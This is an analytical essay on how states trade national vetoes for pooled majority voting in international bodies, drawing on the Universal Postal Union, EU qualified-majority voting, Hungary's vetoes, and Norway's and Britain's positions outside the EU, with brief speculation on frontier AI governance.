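# Formal and effective influence when states pool control over technology

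## What states give up when they give up a veto

Each international organisation has a rule for how many of its member states must agree to a decision. Some rules give every member a veto, the right to block a decision alone, while others let a majority go ahead over the objections of the rest. Governments have had to choose between these rules since they began running technologies jointly, from the telegraph in the 1860s to the Intelsat consortium's communications satellites a century later.

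Suppose a medium-sized state cannot build some technology alone, and twenty other states invite it to join a body that will build and control the technology. Each member would have one vote, and the majority would decide. One minister opposes joining because the other members could outvote the country on something it cares about a great deal. Another supports joining because the country would have no vote at all outside the body. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether the country would have more say over the technology inside the body or outside it. The voting rule alone does not settle that question.

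### Formal and effective influence

A state's "say" can mean either its formal or its effective influence. Formal influence is the power over decisions that a treaty's written rules give a state through a veto, a vote, a voting weight or a seat. Effective influence is how far a state moves outcomes towards what it wants, by whatever means. Researchers calculate formal influence with voting power indices. They look for evidence of effective influence in bargaining success, which is how close the final decision is to what the state wanted at the start.

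Formal and effective influence diverged early in the Universal Postal Union, which states founded in 1874 to run the international mail. Every member had one vote. Letters often crossed a third country, which charged for carrying them. The large states lay on the main routes and collected most of these fees, while Persia and many small South American republics mostly paid them. Most of the small states therefore wanted transit to be free. According to Leonard Woolf's *International Government* (1916), they had still not won free transit after forty years, though the charges had stayed moderate.

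Persia did better on another matter. British and American Christians mailed many Bibles to Persia, and under the Union's rules the sending country kept all the postage. The Persian post had to carry the books inland by camel at its own expense, and Persians sent hardly anything back. Although Persia had one vote and no veto, its delegate made a good case in a speech at a congress and persuaded the other members to let Persia charge the recipient five centimes for each item of printed matter.

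Formal and effective influence both differ from sovereignty and from resources. In *Britain, the EU and the Sovereignty Myth*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Niblett (2016) distinguishes sovereignty, a legal status that states have once other states recognise them, from the power to control what happens to a country. A sovereign state can still fall to an invasion. A state that loses a vote in the European Union (EU) remains sovereign in this legal sense because it can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. Resources such as money, engineers and factories help a state get its way, but a state with plenty of them can still fail in a particular negotiation.

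### Who can block a decision and who can carry one

Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if every member agrees, so each member has a veto. Hill (1928), in *Unanimous Consent in International Organization*, noted that many people thought this rule followed from sovereignty itself, since a sovereign state accepts no limit against its will. The rule appeals to small states because it lets them block the largest member, although it does not let them make that member do anything.

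Consensus means that a body adopts a decision without a vote when no member objects. Any member can still block a decision, but only by objecting openly. Some bodies have consensus as their written rule, while others use it by habit even though their written rule is different. For example, the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) still provides for votes, but the members hardly ever hold one. Gould (2016) found that the use of consensus rose suddenly after 1990, and by 2012 more than 40 per cent of the organisations in the sample worked this way.

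Consensus formally gives every member the same veto, but *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that members differ in how well they can sustain one. This is probably because a small state that holds out alone against its main trading partners may suffer for it in other dealings. The line between consensus and unanimity is also blurry. Sabel's *Majority required* (2006) recounts that delegates at the 1907 Hague conference adopted their final texts "unanimously" even though some abstained or entered reservations.

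Qualified majority voting requires a set majority larger than half. In the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on EU laws, this is usually 55 per cent of the member states with 65 per cent of the population, which now means at least 15 of 27 governments. No state can block a decision alone, but a blocking minority of at least four states that together have more than 35 per cent of the population can. The United Kingdom had 12.7 per cent of the vote when Niblett wrote, so it needed at least three partners, and they could not all be small.

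A state that moves from unanimity to this rule can no longer block a decision alone. It can still join any of many possible blocking minorities, but how much this helps depends on its ability to find allies. It also gains the chance to carry a decision over another state's objection, which unanimity never allows. How often either power matters is less clear than the rule suggests. Niblett reports that ministers in the Council generally reach agreement without needing to outvote anyone, and the treaties keep unanimity for subjects that governments regard as sensitive.

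Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, for example by population, payment or use. At the International Institute of Agriculture, which states set up in Rome in 1905, each member chose one of five groups, and its group determined both its votes and its contribution. The weights and the threshold together determine who can block a decision, and they can give one state a veto that the others lack. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to states in financial trouble, changes to the founding articles need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States is the only member with more than 15 per cent, so it is the only one that can block such a change by itself.

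### Pooling and delegation

States that pool a decision give up their vetoes and decide together under a rule that lets a majority outvote the rest. They can also lose control through delegation, by handing decisions to an independent body such as the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. Abbott and Biersteker (2024), in *Soft Pooling*, criticize scholars for often conflating the two. The risks differ, because an independent body may pursue its own agenda, whereas the danger to a state under pooling is that other states will outvote it.

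Delegation and pooling also vary separately in practice. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, scored 72 organisations on both for the year 2010 and found almost no correlation (r = 0.02). At the International Maritime Organization, which makes rules for safety at sea, states decide by simple majority with one vote each, while the staff does little beyond secretarial work. In the Andean Community, a South American bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but every member has kept its veto over final decisions. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scores zero on both scales.

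Hooghe and Marks's measure of pooling also includes whether a decision binds a state that has not ratified it. If each state must ratify a decision before being bound by it, and can refuse, a state loses rather little by being outvoted. A state concedes much more by accepting a majority rule that binds everyone at once, even if the voting threshold is the same.

### What happens without a decision, and without the body

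The value of a veto depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the members reach no decision. Before the Postal Union, states made postal treaties in pairs, and each tried to make the foreigner pay. A half-ounce letter from the United States to Australia cost 5 cents, 33 cents, 45 cents, 60 cents or $1.02, depending on the route. If the founding congress had failed, those rates would have stayed. France, which thought it earned good money under the old system, held up the formation of the Union. A veto protects a government in that position well, because blocking a decision keeps the old rates in place. For the same reason, a veto gives nothing to a government that needs those rates changed.

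The other quantity is the outside option, or what a state can obtain by leaving the body or acting without it. At one postal congress, most of the delegates wanted to change a foreign postage rate. The French delegate said he would vote against the change and refuse to accept it. He lost the vote, and France had to either sign or leave the Union and arrange its foreign mail alone. Woolf writes that the government took less than a day to decide, and France signed and ratified. The threat failed because everyone could see how much France would lose by leaving.

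Britain had a better outside option when wireless telegraphy arrived. The British Marconi company had exclusive contracts for traffic between ships and the coast, and its stations in Britain and Italy would refuse messages from any rival system. Many in Britain expected this private monopoly to be a great asset to the navy in a war, and the government resisted an international agreement. *Public International Unions* (Reinsch, 1911) reports that the other powers also saw the monopoly's military value and kept opposing it until a 1906 convention guaranteed open wireless communication. Control of the technology gave Britain some time and a strong position, but did not let it keep the monopoly.

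A veto over the full body is worth less when the other states can go ahead without the objector. Reinsch describes how members of a union who could not get everyone's agreement were free to form a restricted union among themselves. If it proved useful, other members tended to join until it included everyone.

### How the technical unions came to majority voting

Nineteenth-century diplomatic conferences decided matters of substance by unanimity, and Sabel names technical unions such as the International Telegraph Union as the only formal exceptions. States founded the Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865. Its regular conferences could not change the basic treaty, only the detailed regulations on matters such as tariffs, opening hours and how to count the words in a telegram. In 1874 the postal states went further and let a majority at their congress amend the treaty itself. Stricter rules applied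 between congresses, when members voted by correspondence. Changing sixteen of the articles or adding any new provision required unanimity, changing thirteen others required two-thirds, and settling questions of interpretation required a simple majority.

Writers at the time disagreed about how far this amounted to majority rule. Reinsch wrote in 1911 that unanimity was still the general practice of the unions and that states had shown little readiness to submit to a majority. He listed exceptions, including the postal votes by correspondence. Woolf replied that Reinsch had overlooked what happened at the congress, where a majority was always enough. They disagreed partly because the formal rules differed from practice. Each revised postal treaty still needed every government's signature and ratification, so a state could formally refuse. But according to Woolf, postal administrations put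 new rules into force without waiting for ratification, and governments never seriously considered refusing. Woolf was arguing for international government, so his account calls for some caution, but the French episode fits it.

States put up with giving up the veto because the default was bad and staying out was usually worse. Reinsch thought that exclusion was the real sanction behind the unions, because a country cut off from the most important of them would face something close to commercial standstill. The subject was also narrow, and officials had few national traditions to defend in it. Majorities took care not to push too hard, and the postal treaty was full of exceptions like the one for Persia.

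The large states had also found ways around the rule of one vote each. Colonies had votes, so Britain with its empire had eight, France four, Germany three and the United States two, though the British colonies did not always vote with London. Howland (2014), in *An alternative mode of international order*, treats this mixed membership of sovereign states, vassals and colonies as a departure from the ordinary society of states. The great powers also nearly always got seats on the committees that did the real work, until the small states protested at the congress of 1906 and won at least one committee seat each. Woolf does not separate the effect of these advantages from that of compromise, so we cannot tell from his account which of the two kept transit charges in place.

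States accepted majority votes on some important matters. Under the Sugar Convention of 1902, which fourteen states eventually signed, a commission of their representatives decided by majority whether a country was subsidising its sugar and what duty members had to impose on that sugar, so members could outvote a government on its own tariffs. But when Switzerland proposed an international labour bureau in 1890, the British delegates said that they could not leave their labour laws to the discretion of a foreign power. Hooghe and Marks found a similar pattern in the organisations of 2010. Those with many members pool more authority, and those that cover a broad range of subjects pool less, presumably because a government can't foresee which vote will hurt it at home.

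### Where the views part

People who have studied this record, and the much larger one since, hold roughly three views. The first is that a state loses influence when it gives up its veto, because others can then impose decisions it would have blocked. Niblett's paper argues the opposite, that pooling adds influence because a state helps make rules that apply far beyond its borders. The third view is that the voting rule matters little, because powerful states can pay, threaten or leave, and so prevail under any rule.

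The disagreement is partly about what counts as influence. A government that counts the decisions it could have stopped will get a different answer from one that counts the decisions it wanted and got. It is also partly about whether states that were outvoted after vetoes were removed, most of all in the EU, fared worse as a result. Much also depends on what each state could have done outside the body, which is hard to observe because a threat to leave can work even if no one voices it.

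It is unclear whether any of this carries over to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few firms in the United States and China do most of the development. A postal service needed foreign post offices to deliver its letters abroad, whereas an AI developer needs much less from most foreign governments, though a handful of countries supply the machines that make its chips.

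## The case that a lost veto is lost influence

Opponents of majority voting often argue from sovereignty. BrexitCentral's *How the British conception of sovereignty makes EU membership untenable*, an opinion piece on a pro-Brexit website, treats sovereignty as zero-sum, so that any authority the EU gains is a loss to the United Kingdom. Niblett's distinction answers this argument fairly easily, since a state that loses a vote is still sovereign. A better argument, based only on outcomes, is that a veto guarantees that a state will get nothing worse than the default outcome, and that the state can also trade the veto for concessions on other matters. A state that accepts majority rule gives up both advantages on future issues that nobody can foresee.

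### What a veto guarantees

Suppose the members of a body are deciding how strict a rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rule stands at 40 and will stay there if they fail to agree. One state wants 30, and all the others want 70. Each state's loss is the distance between the outcome and the level it wanted.

Suppose a state wants a rule set at 30, the present rule is 40, and the other states want 70. Under unanimity, the state will accept anything from 20 to 40, because nothing in that range is further from 30 than the present rule. The others will accept anything from 40 to 100. The two ranges meet only at 40, so the rule stays there, 10 points from what the state wants. Under majority rule, the others adopt 70, which is 40 points from what the state wants, so losing its veto leaves it 30 points worse off on this issue. If the others had wanted 100, the state would have ended up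 70 points away under majority rule but still only 10 with a veto.

More generally, if the default outcome is d and the state's preferred outcome is w, a veto keeps the state's loss at or below |d − w|, whatever the others want. This holds even if the state has no allies, money or skilled diplomats. A government that expects to stand alone therefore has good reason to value a veto, as the Soviet Union did when it defended its own in the atomic energy talks of 1946.

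However, the guarantee covers only the body's own decisions. A veto can't stop a foreign army or a collapse in prices, and either can make the default worse while the members argue. Every other member also holds a veto. Suppose the default is 90 instead of 40, and one other member wants 95. Nearly everyone wants a lower number, but that member blocks every cut. The state that wants 30 loses 60 under unanimity and only 40 if a majority can adopt 70, so it is 20 points better off when everyone gives up the veto. A government choosing between the two rules therefore has to guess how often it will want to keep things as they are.

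### Votes on issues that nobody foresaw

The guess is hard because a treaty lasts much longer than the government that signs it. In 1957 France and five neighbours founded the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. Their treaty scheduled a large extension of majority voting for January 1966, when ministers would start deciding subjects such as farm prices by qualified majority. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission needed twelve of the seventeen votes to pass, and the other five members had thirteen, so they could outvote France. As that date approached, France's president was Charles de Gaulle, who had come to power after the signing and did not accept the arrangement.

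The quarrel began in 1965, when the Commission proposed to finance the common farm policy in a way that would have given the Community its own revenue and the European Parliament more say over the budget. France wanted the farm money but opposed the other two changes. When the talks failed at the end of June, de Gaulle withdrew France's permanent representative, and French ministers boycotted the Council for about seven months in what became known as the "empty chair" crisis. During the boycott, France demanded curbs on the Commission and an assurance that the other member states would not outvote it where very important national interests were at stake.

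The six governments reached a settlement in Luxembourg in January 1966. France's five partners accepted that when a member had very important interests at stake, ministers would try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution that everyone could adopt. France declared that in such cases the discussion must continue until all six agreed. The five did not accept this, and the Luxembourg compromise records that the governments disagreed about what to do if ministers failed to find such a solution.

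Nobody amended the treaty, so France had no new legal right. But for most of the next two decades governments behaved as though it had one, and they seldom voted even where the treaty allowed it. The practice had limits. In 1982 Britain invoked the compromise to block a rise in farm prices because it wanted a smaller contribution to the Community budget. Most of the other members, including France, voted the rise through anyway.

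The crisis shows that a government may refuse to honour an open-ended promise that its predecessors made. It is weaker evidence that losing a veto means losing influence, since France got most of the veto's protection back without a treaty change. France succeeded because the other five were unwilling to run the Community without it, and a small member such as Luxembourg could hardly have done the same by boycotting meetings.

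A better example for this view is the EU's 2015 vote on relocating asylum seekers. More than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe that year, most of them landing in Greece and Italy. An emergency clause in the EU treaties let ministers adopt temporary asylum measures by qualified majority. On 22 September they used it to decide that other members would take in 120,000 asylum seekers, on top of 40,000 covered by a decision a week earlier. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against, and Finland abstained. The four opponents had about 9 per cent of the EU's population, far short of a blocking minority. They had accepted the treaties years earlier, when hardly anyone expected such a vote.

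Slovakia and Hungary asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision. They pointed out, among other things, that national leaders had called for consensus on relocation that June. In September 2017 the court dismissed both cases. It held that the leaders could not change a voting rule set by the treaties, and that the emergency clause allowed a majority decision. Few people had moved by then, but the court held that this did not make the decision unlawful, because the ministers could not have predicted it in 2015.

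The members relocated about 35,000 of the 160,000 people originally planned under the two decisions. Hungary took none of the 1,294 people that the September decision had assigned to it. Poland had voted in favour, but its next government also refused to take part. In 2020, long after the scheme had expired, the court found that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken EU law.

The opponents lost the vote and the court cases but still avoided most of what they had opposed, because the scheme depended on their own officials to carry it out. They did not, however, regain the veto. Von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024), in *The State of Consensus in the EU*, describe how Hungary and Poland later tried to move a reform of asylum law up to the European Council, where national leaders decide by unanimity. The other members refused. The two governments then withheld their agreement from the leaders'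 joint conclusions on migration for several months, and the European Council's president issued some of the text in his own name.

The same vote also shows that national vetoes can help or harm a government when an unforeseen issue arises. Under unanimity, any one of the four opponents could have blocked the scheme and left Italy and Greece without even the promise of relocation. A government that cannot foresee future issues cannot know whether it will want to block a measure or need one that others would block. It can, however, limit the subjects on which a majority may bind it. Denmark and the United Kingdom stayed out of the relocation scheme because they had negotiated opt-outs from EU asylum policy.

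### Trading a veto for something else

In the numerical example, the reluctant state loses 30 points when the rule moves from 40 to 70, and every other member gains 30. With twenty other members, the gains total 600 points, though adding them assumes that points mean the same thing to different governments, which is doubtful. The other members can therefore offer the state something on another subject that it values at more than 30 points, and everyone ends up better off than at 40. Under majority rule, they have no reason to offer it anything.

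Governments can even block a decision they hardly mind in order to force concessions on an unrelated matter. Von Ondarza and Stürzer call this a tactical veto. It works best when the other members need the decision soon and would rather make the concession than accept a delay.

Hungary under Viktor Orbán, prime minister until 2026, used the veto more than any other member state. In December 2025 the EU agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic did not want to pay, so the other 24 members took on the whole sum, according to Meduza's *EU approves large loan to Ukraine and 20th sanctions package against Russia* (2026). In February 2026 Hungary announced that it would veto the loan because Russian oil had stopped reaching it through the Druzhba pipeline across Ukraine. It could do this because one last regulation, an amendment to the EU budget, needed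 unanimity (Euronews, 2026). The same dispute held up a new package of sanctions on Russia. Orbán lost an election on 12 April, Ukraine restored the oil flow, and the EU approved both measures on 23 April.

Hungary got its oil, but it isn't clear that the veto was the reason. OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw, thought that Ukraine had restored the supply with Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, in mind. It expected Magyar to end Hungary's systematic use of the veto as a bargaining tool.

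Magyar's government has been friendlier but has kept using the veto. The EU divides its membership talks with Ukraine into six clusters of subjects, and each needs unanimous consent to open. Hungary let two open in June and July 2026, then blocked the next two until Ukraine agreed to legislate on the schooling of national minorities, which include ethnic Hungarians. UNN's *Hungary lifts veto on advancing Ukraine's EU accession* (2026) reported that Hungary dropped its objection on 7 October and that Ukraine's parliament was due to vote on 12 October. The clusters opened the day after the vote was due, according to Euronews' *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto* (2026). Hungary also held up the last two, without giving a reason. Diplomats told the Kyiv Independent, in *Hungary lifts block on further progress for Ukraine, Moldova EU membership bids*, that the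 new government had wanted to avoid looking soft on Kyiv. EU ambassadors approved a first step towards opening them on 20 November, but UA.News' *Hungary has lifted its veto on moving forward with negotiations* (2026) notes that later steps still need every member's consent.

Minority rights are a normal subject for membership talks, so this veto was less purely tactical than the one in the oil dispute. Other members have used their vetoes in much the same way. In *Reining in the Enlargement Vetoes*, Subotić and Cvetanova (2025) count at least 49 points in the talks with a candidate country at which any member can say no. Croatia stopped Montenegro from closing a chapter in 2024 because of a resolution about a wartime concentration camp. Bulgaria gained the most. It demanded that North Macedonia recognise Bulgarians in its constitution, and this demand became part of the terms of the talks,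 so North Macedonia would have to meet it even if the EU dropped unanimity.

These cases support the premise that a government can get something in return for lifting its veto. But what it can get is limited, because the other members can work around a persistent blocker, as the 24 did when they took on the debt for Ukraine, and because each government that trades its veto must deal with 26 others that can do the same. Much of what members extract in this way comes from the candidate countries, which have no vote, but some comes from fellow members that wanted the decision.

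Governments have also created more vetoes than they needed to. *A Europe that Acts* (2026), a paper from the Berlin institute IEP, points out that the treaties require unanimity only at the start and end of the membership process. Members extended it to the steps in between by habit. They could remove most of these added vetoes without amending the treaties, but all of them would have to agree.

### Why small states want to keep the veto in foreign policy

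Despite this record, many small states are not keen to abolish the veto, at least in foreign policy. Von Ondarza and Stürzer report that each member has a few matters on which it will not accept being outvoted. For Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania that is policy towards Russia, and for Greece and Cyprus it is policy towards Turkey. If a majority misjudged Russia or Turkey, these neighbouring states would bear the consequences first, while most of the governments voting would be far away. The guarantee argument suits such cases because the possible loss is very large, and a government may care more about ruling it out than about its average result.

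Small states also fear the large members. Germany has 18.7 per cent of the EU's population and France 15.1 per cent, so the two need only a few partners to block a decision. Estonia has 0.3 per cent, and all three Baltic states together have about 1.4 per cent. Högenauer and Mišík note in *Small States in EU Policy-Making* that the five largest members have over 60 per cent of the population. The other 22 therefore cannot reach the 65 per cent threshold even if they all agree.

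The argument came up again in September 2026, when eleven governments, including those of Germany, France and Romania, wrote to the EU's foreign policy chief against "obstructive" vetoes. According to EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026), they wanted members to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes and to make more use of constructive abstention, which lets a state stay out of a decision without blocking it. They also wanted to explore a treaty clause that allows a switch to majority voting. Any state that opposed the switch would have to give "substantiated vital reasons". No Baltic state signed. Using the clause requires unanimity, so a member that wants to keep its veto can block the switch.

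Romania's signature caused a row at home. In October its Senate adopted a declaration calling on the government to stop supporting the plan, as reported in Antena 3's *Scandal uriaș după ce Oana Țoiu a semnat pentru limitarea veto-ului României* (2026). The senators objected that constructive abstention is no substitute for a veto, because the decision still commits the Union. They also objected to having to justify a veto to the other members, which could in practice make the veto depend on the majority's approval. France took much the same position in 1966, when it refused to let the other members decide how long its vital interests counted.

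How well the veto protects the Baltic states depends on the decision. Latvia can use it to stop the EU from signing a soft agreement with Russia. The veto does much less to preserve sanctions, because the EU has adopted its main economic sanctions on Russia for six months at a time, and they lapse unless every member agrees to renew them. Another member can therefore bring about the outcome Latvia fears by vetoing the renewal. Latvia also cannot use its veto to obtain tougher measures. In ERR News' *Latvian president on Baltic fatigue*, a report on a December 2026 conference, President Edgars Rinkēvičs acknowledged limits to how far the Baltic states could push the EU towards harsher sanctions, and recommended working with like-minded neighbours.

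The Baltic governments seem to see the difference between formal and effective influence. Subotić and Cvetanova list them among the reported supporters of a German-Slovenian proposal to use majority voting for the early steps of EU membership talks, where Hungary was holding up Ukraine. The change would also weaken the Baltic states' own ability to hold up candidates. All three were among eight members that had kept Serbia from opening a negotiating cluster, and those eight have only about 11 per cent of the EU's population, too little to block it under majority voting.

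## The case that states gain influence by pooling control

The Baltic governments were ready to weaken their own vetoes because Hungary was using its veto to hold up something they wanted. The general argument for pooling is that a state that gives up its veto gets a share in decisions that bind all the other members. Since those members' decisions affect it anyway, it ends up with more say over what happens to it.

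### A right to block in exchange for a share in decisions

Geoffrey Howe, who had been Margaret Thatcher's foreign secretary for six years, made this case in his resignation speech to the House of Commons in November 1990. Howe (1990) argued that Britain would have had "more, not less, influence over the Europe in which we live today" if it had joined the European Community at the start.

For example, the Community's six founders had settled its farm policy before Britain joined in 1973, and Britain received little from it. According to UK Parliament's *Britain and EEC to Single European Act*, Britain was the third poorest member but was set to become the biggest net contributor to the Community's budget. It won a rebate only in 1984, after threatening to halt its payments. The other members also badly wanted to increase the Community's revenue, which Britain could veto, so the episode also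 supports defenders of the veto.

Howe was more worried about the planned single currency. Thatcher had just told MPs that she would veto any arrangement that jeopardised the pound. Howe told the House that "the risk is not imposition but isolation", because the other eleven members could not force Britain to take part, but they could go ahead without it and leave it with no say in the rules.

They did go ahead, and Britain stayed out under an opt-out. But it is hard to call this a loss of influence that Britain should have regretted, because a say in a joint project is worth little to a state that is better off outside it. Niblett, who shares Howe's general view, and the economics commentator Martin Wolf both count control over monetary policy among the things Britain did well to keep. In *Brexit will damage the UK*, a column written before the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, Wolf describes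 the euro as the EU's worst case of a gap between those who decide and those who answer to voters.

Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, gave the argument a more general form. In *International liberalism reconsidered* (Keohane, 1990), he argued that international institutions cannot enforce rules on governments and must persuade them. In a 1995 essay, he applied this to sovereignty. He argued that legal supremacy no longer gives a government control over what happens at home, because firms make decisions globally and other states' policies have effects across borders. But it still gives the government authority that it can trade away "in return for influence over others' policies".

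How much a state gains depends on its size. Wolf accepts that the United States can influence the world without an arrangement like the EU, but argues that Britain cannot. Middle-sized states that depend on AI systems built abroad may be closer to Britain's position than to America's. Niblett points out that the EU negotiated on behalf of 500 million people, while Britain alone would negotiate for 65 million. The EU had trade agreements with more than 50 countries, compared with 20 for the United States. However, *The UK's sovereignty myth*, an article from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, puts the average time to conclude a trade agreement at almost seven years for the EU and three and a half for the United States.

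Howe had defined sovereignty as a nation's practical capacity to maximise its influence. Critics replied that his side was misusing the word, and Malcolm (1991), in *Power Is Not Authority*, objected that the definition confused power with legal authority. Some defenders of pooling, including Brittan (1990) and later Niblett, accepted that distinction. The claim that states gain influence by pooling control does not depend on Howe's definition.

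### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of reaching agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out when a rational person would accept majority rule. They imagined someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which issues would come up. They were thinking of citizens, but the reasoning can be applied to states.

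Suppose a group has N members and K of them must agree before it can act. Each member faces an external cost, C(K), which is its expected loss from decisions that others take against its wishes. C(K) falls as K rises and reaches zero at unanimity (K = N), when the group cannot act without the member's consent. Each member also faces a decision-making cost, D(K), which rises with K and covers the time and effort of reaching agreement and the value of agreements the group fails to reach. The best rule for the member is the K that minimizes C(K) + D(K).

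Buchanan and Tullock expected D(K), the time and effort needed to reach agreement, to rise very steeply near unanimity. Under unanimity, each member can hold out for most of the gain because the others cannot replace a member who asks for too much, as they could if only some members had to agree. Hungary's tactical vetoes are an example. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the same book, they conclude that everyone should prefer unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. The case for majority voting therefore depends on agreement being hard to reach.

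A simple calculation suggests that a unanimity rule can often block proposals that each state is likely to favour. Suppose nine states vote on a proposal, and each favours it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The proposal passes with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, under unanimity, and more than 99.9 per cent under simple majority, which requires five votes. With 27 states, the chance of passing under unanimity falls to about 6 per cent.

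With the same numbers, each of the nine states can expect a simple majority to outvote its opposition on about 10 per cent of all proposals, and almost never to reject a proposal it favours. Under unanimity, nobody can outvote it, but about 51 per cent of all proposals are ones that it favours and another state blocks.

However, the gain from giving up the veto depends on the assumption that the states' preferences are independent. If all nine states always want the same thing, the proposal passes 90 per cent of the time under either rule, and giving up the veto gains nothing. If eight usually agree and the ninth usually differs, the ninth usually loses under majority rule, even though the group does very well on average. Buchanan and Tullock assume that a member expects to be on different sides at different times, so a government that knows it will often stand alone has no reason to accept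 their conclusion.

The calculation also treats proposals as fixed. In practice, negotiators amend a text until the most reluctant member can accept it, so unanimity produces agreement more often than the calculated 39 per cent, though the agreements are often weaker. Under majority rule, negotiators need to satisfy only five states, so they may make less effort to satisfy the other four, and each state's chance of liking the proposal could fall below 0.9.

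### When another state's veto protects the default

In the earlier example, one state wanted a rule at 30 and used its veto to keep it at 40, while twenty others wanted 70. The veto leaves the rule 30 points below what the twenty want, whereas majority rule would set it at 70.

Suppose the 21 members face 21 issues of this kind, and each is the lone objector once. Under unanimity, a state loses 10 points on the issue where it objects and 30 on each of the other twenty, or 610 in all. Under majority rule, it loses 40 points on the issue where it objects and nothing on the others. Every member is much better off without vetoes, as long as the members take turns objecting and the issues matter equally to them.

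The example also raises a problem for the idea that nobody suffers from others' decisions under unanimity. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, replied to Buchanan and Tullock that people cannot escape exposure to the authority of others, and that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. A government that leaves things as they are is also making a choice. In Rae's illustration, a unanimity rule would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat when the alternative was to feed someone's sick child.

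On the single market, Britain was in the same position as the twenty. The Community had abolished tariffs between its members, but differing national standards still kept out many goods, and adopting common standards generally required unanimity. In 1985, Arthur Cockfield, a British member of the European Commission, listed about 300 measures to remove such barriers. The Single European Act, a treaty signed in February 1986, let ministers adopt most of them by qualified majority.

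Thatcher accepted the change although she disliked giving up national powers. According to Wolf, she did so because the single market would probably have been impossible without it. David Green, a critic of the EU, similarly writes in Civitas' *Standing Up to the EU Despots* that she hoped to outvote the countries that were keeping trade barriers. In her *Statement Before the European Parliament in Support of the Single European Act* in December 1986, she was still praising the Act and boasting that Britain had been among the first to ratify it. She later said that she did not like it, and historians still argue about how she could have signed it, according to Bienek's (2020) doctoral thesis on British policy towards the Act.

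The Single European Act took effect in July 1987, and the minister Lynda Chalker soon told Parliament that it had already unblocked a vehicle emissions standard. Britain supported the standard, but the unanimity rule had let Denmark veto it, according to *Single European Act* in Hansard, the official record of debates. Denmark wanted stricter limits, but its veto had kept a weaker default in place.

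Green thinks that Thatcher fell into a trap, and later events partly support his view. She had kept unanimity for taxes, the free movement of people and workers' rights, but the Act also allowed majority votes on health and safety at work. Thatcher had expected to use majority voting for another purpose, but in 1993 other governments used the health and safety clause to limit the working week to 48 hours. Britain abstained, challenged the law in the Court of Justice and lost most of its case in 1996. It had at least negotiated an exception that let individual workers agree to longer hours.

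### States that are bound without a vote

If pooling adds influence, states that kept their full legal freedom should have less say over the rules that affect them. Norway is the usual example. Its voters rejected European Community membership in 1972 and EU membership in 1994, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. These countries apply the market's rules, but Bruegel points out that only EU members decide them. An official Norwegian review in 2012 estimated that Norway had adopted about three-quarters of the EU law that applied to a full member.

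Norway has some say in EU law. Its experts sit on committees that advise the European Commission on early drafts, and it can lobby. It also has something close to a veto, because a new EU law enters the European Economic Area agreement only with the consent of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. But if they refuse, the related part of the agreement can lapse, and Norwegian firms may lose access to that part of the market.

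That default makes refusal unattractive. In 2011 Norway's government announced that it would reject an EU law opening the delivery of light letters to competition. No Norwegian government had gone so far before. The EU had not suspended anything by 2013, when a new government took office and dropped the objection. Norway thus has much formal freedom but little effective influence over what the rules contain, roughly as Howe's side would predict.

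The comparison makes Norway's position look worse than it is. Norway would have only about 1 per cent of the EU's population, so as a member it might have ended up with nearly the same rules. It also stays out of the common farm and fisheries policies, which mattered a lot to the voters who rejected membership. Accepting many rules on issues that voters pay little attention to may be a reasonable trade for control over fish. Norway may well have wanted many of the rules it adopted, in which case it gave up little by adopting them.

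Britain is a harder test, because it had much more influence to lose. As a member, it was on the winning side in 87 per cent of the Council's votes from 2009 to 2015. It also held the Commission's financial services post until its commissioner resigned after the referendum. After it left the single market at the end of 2020, it could write its own rules.

Since leaving the EU, Britain has changed fewer of the rules it inherited than supporters of leaving hoped. In 2023 the government abandoned a plan to let most inherited EU law expire at the end of the year, and it extended its acceptance of the EU's product safety mark indefinitely for many goods. Before the referendum, Bruegel put the single market's share of Britain's goods trade at 52 per cent, and exporters to that market had to meet its standards whatever Parliament decided.

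In May 2025 Britain and the EU agreed to work towards a deal on food, plants and animals under which Britain would update its rules whenever the EU changed the corresponding ones. The deal would spare exporters most of the border checks created by Britain's departure from the EU. The EU's Court of Justice would be the final authority on what EU law means. The EU would consult Britain while drafting new rules, but Britain would have no vote on them. The two sides also agreed to work towards linking their carbon markets on similar terms. Britain thus accepted that it would follow EU rules on these subjects without the vote it had as a member.

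These deals cover only part of the economy, and a British government chose them because it thought they were worthwhile. In other areas, independence has sometimes been an advantage. In 2025 the United States set a basic tariff of 10 per cent on most British goods and 15 per cent on most goods from the EU, although Niblett had predicted that Britain was unlikely to strike better trade deals alone. The lower rate may be due less to British bargaining than to the surplus that American figures show in goods trade with Britain. Still, a bigger bloc doesn't always get better terms. The evidence for pooling is strongest where a state depends on a large neighbour's market and would have to follow its rules anyway.

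### One large loss against many small gains

Counting wins and losses can mislead if the losses are much larger. In the nine-state calculation, majority rule is better for a state only if being outvoted hurts it less than about five times as much as missing a decision it wanted. A tax on a minor product will easily meet that condition. A decision that exposes a country to invasion or ruins its main industry may not, and no number of helpful product standards would make up for it.

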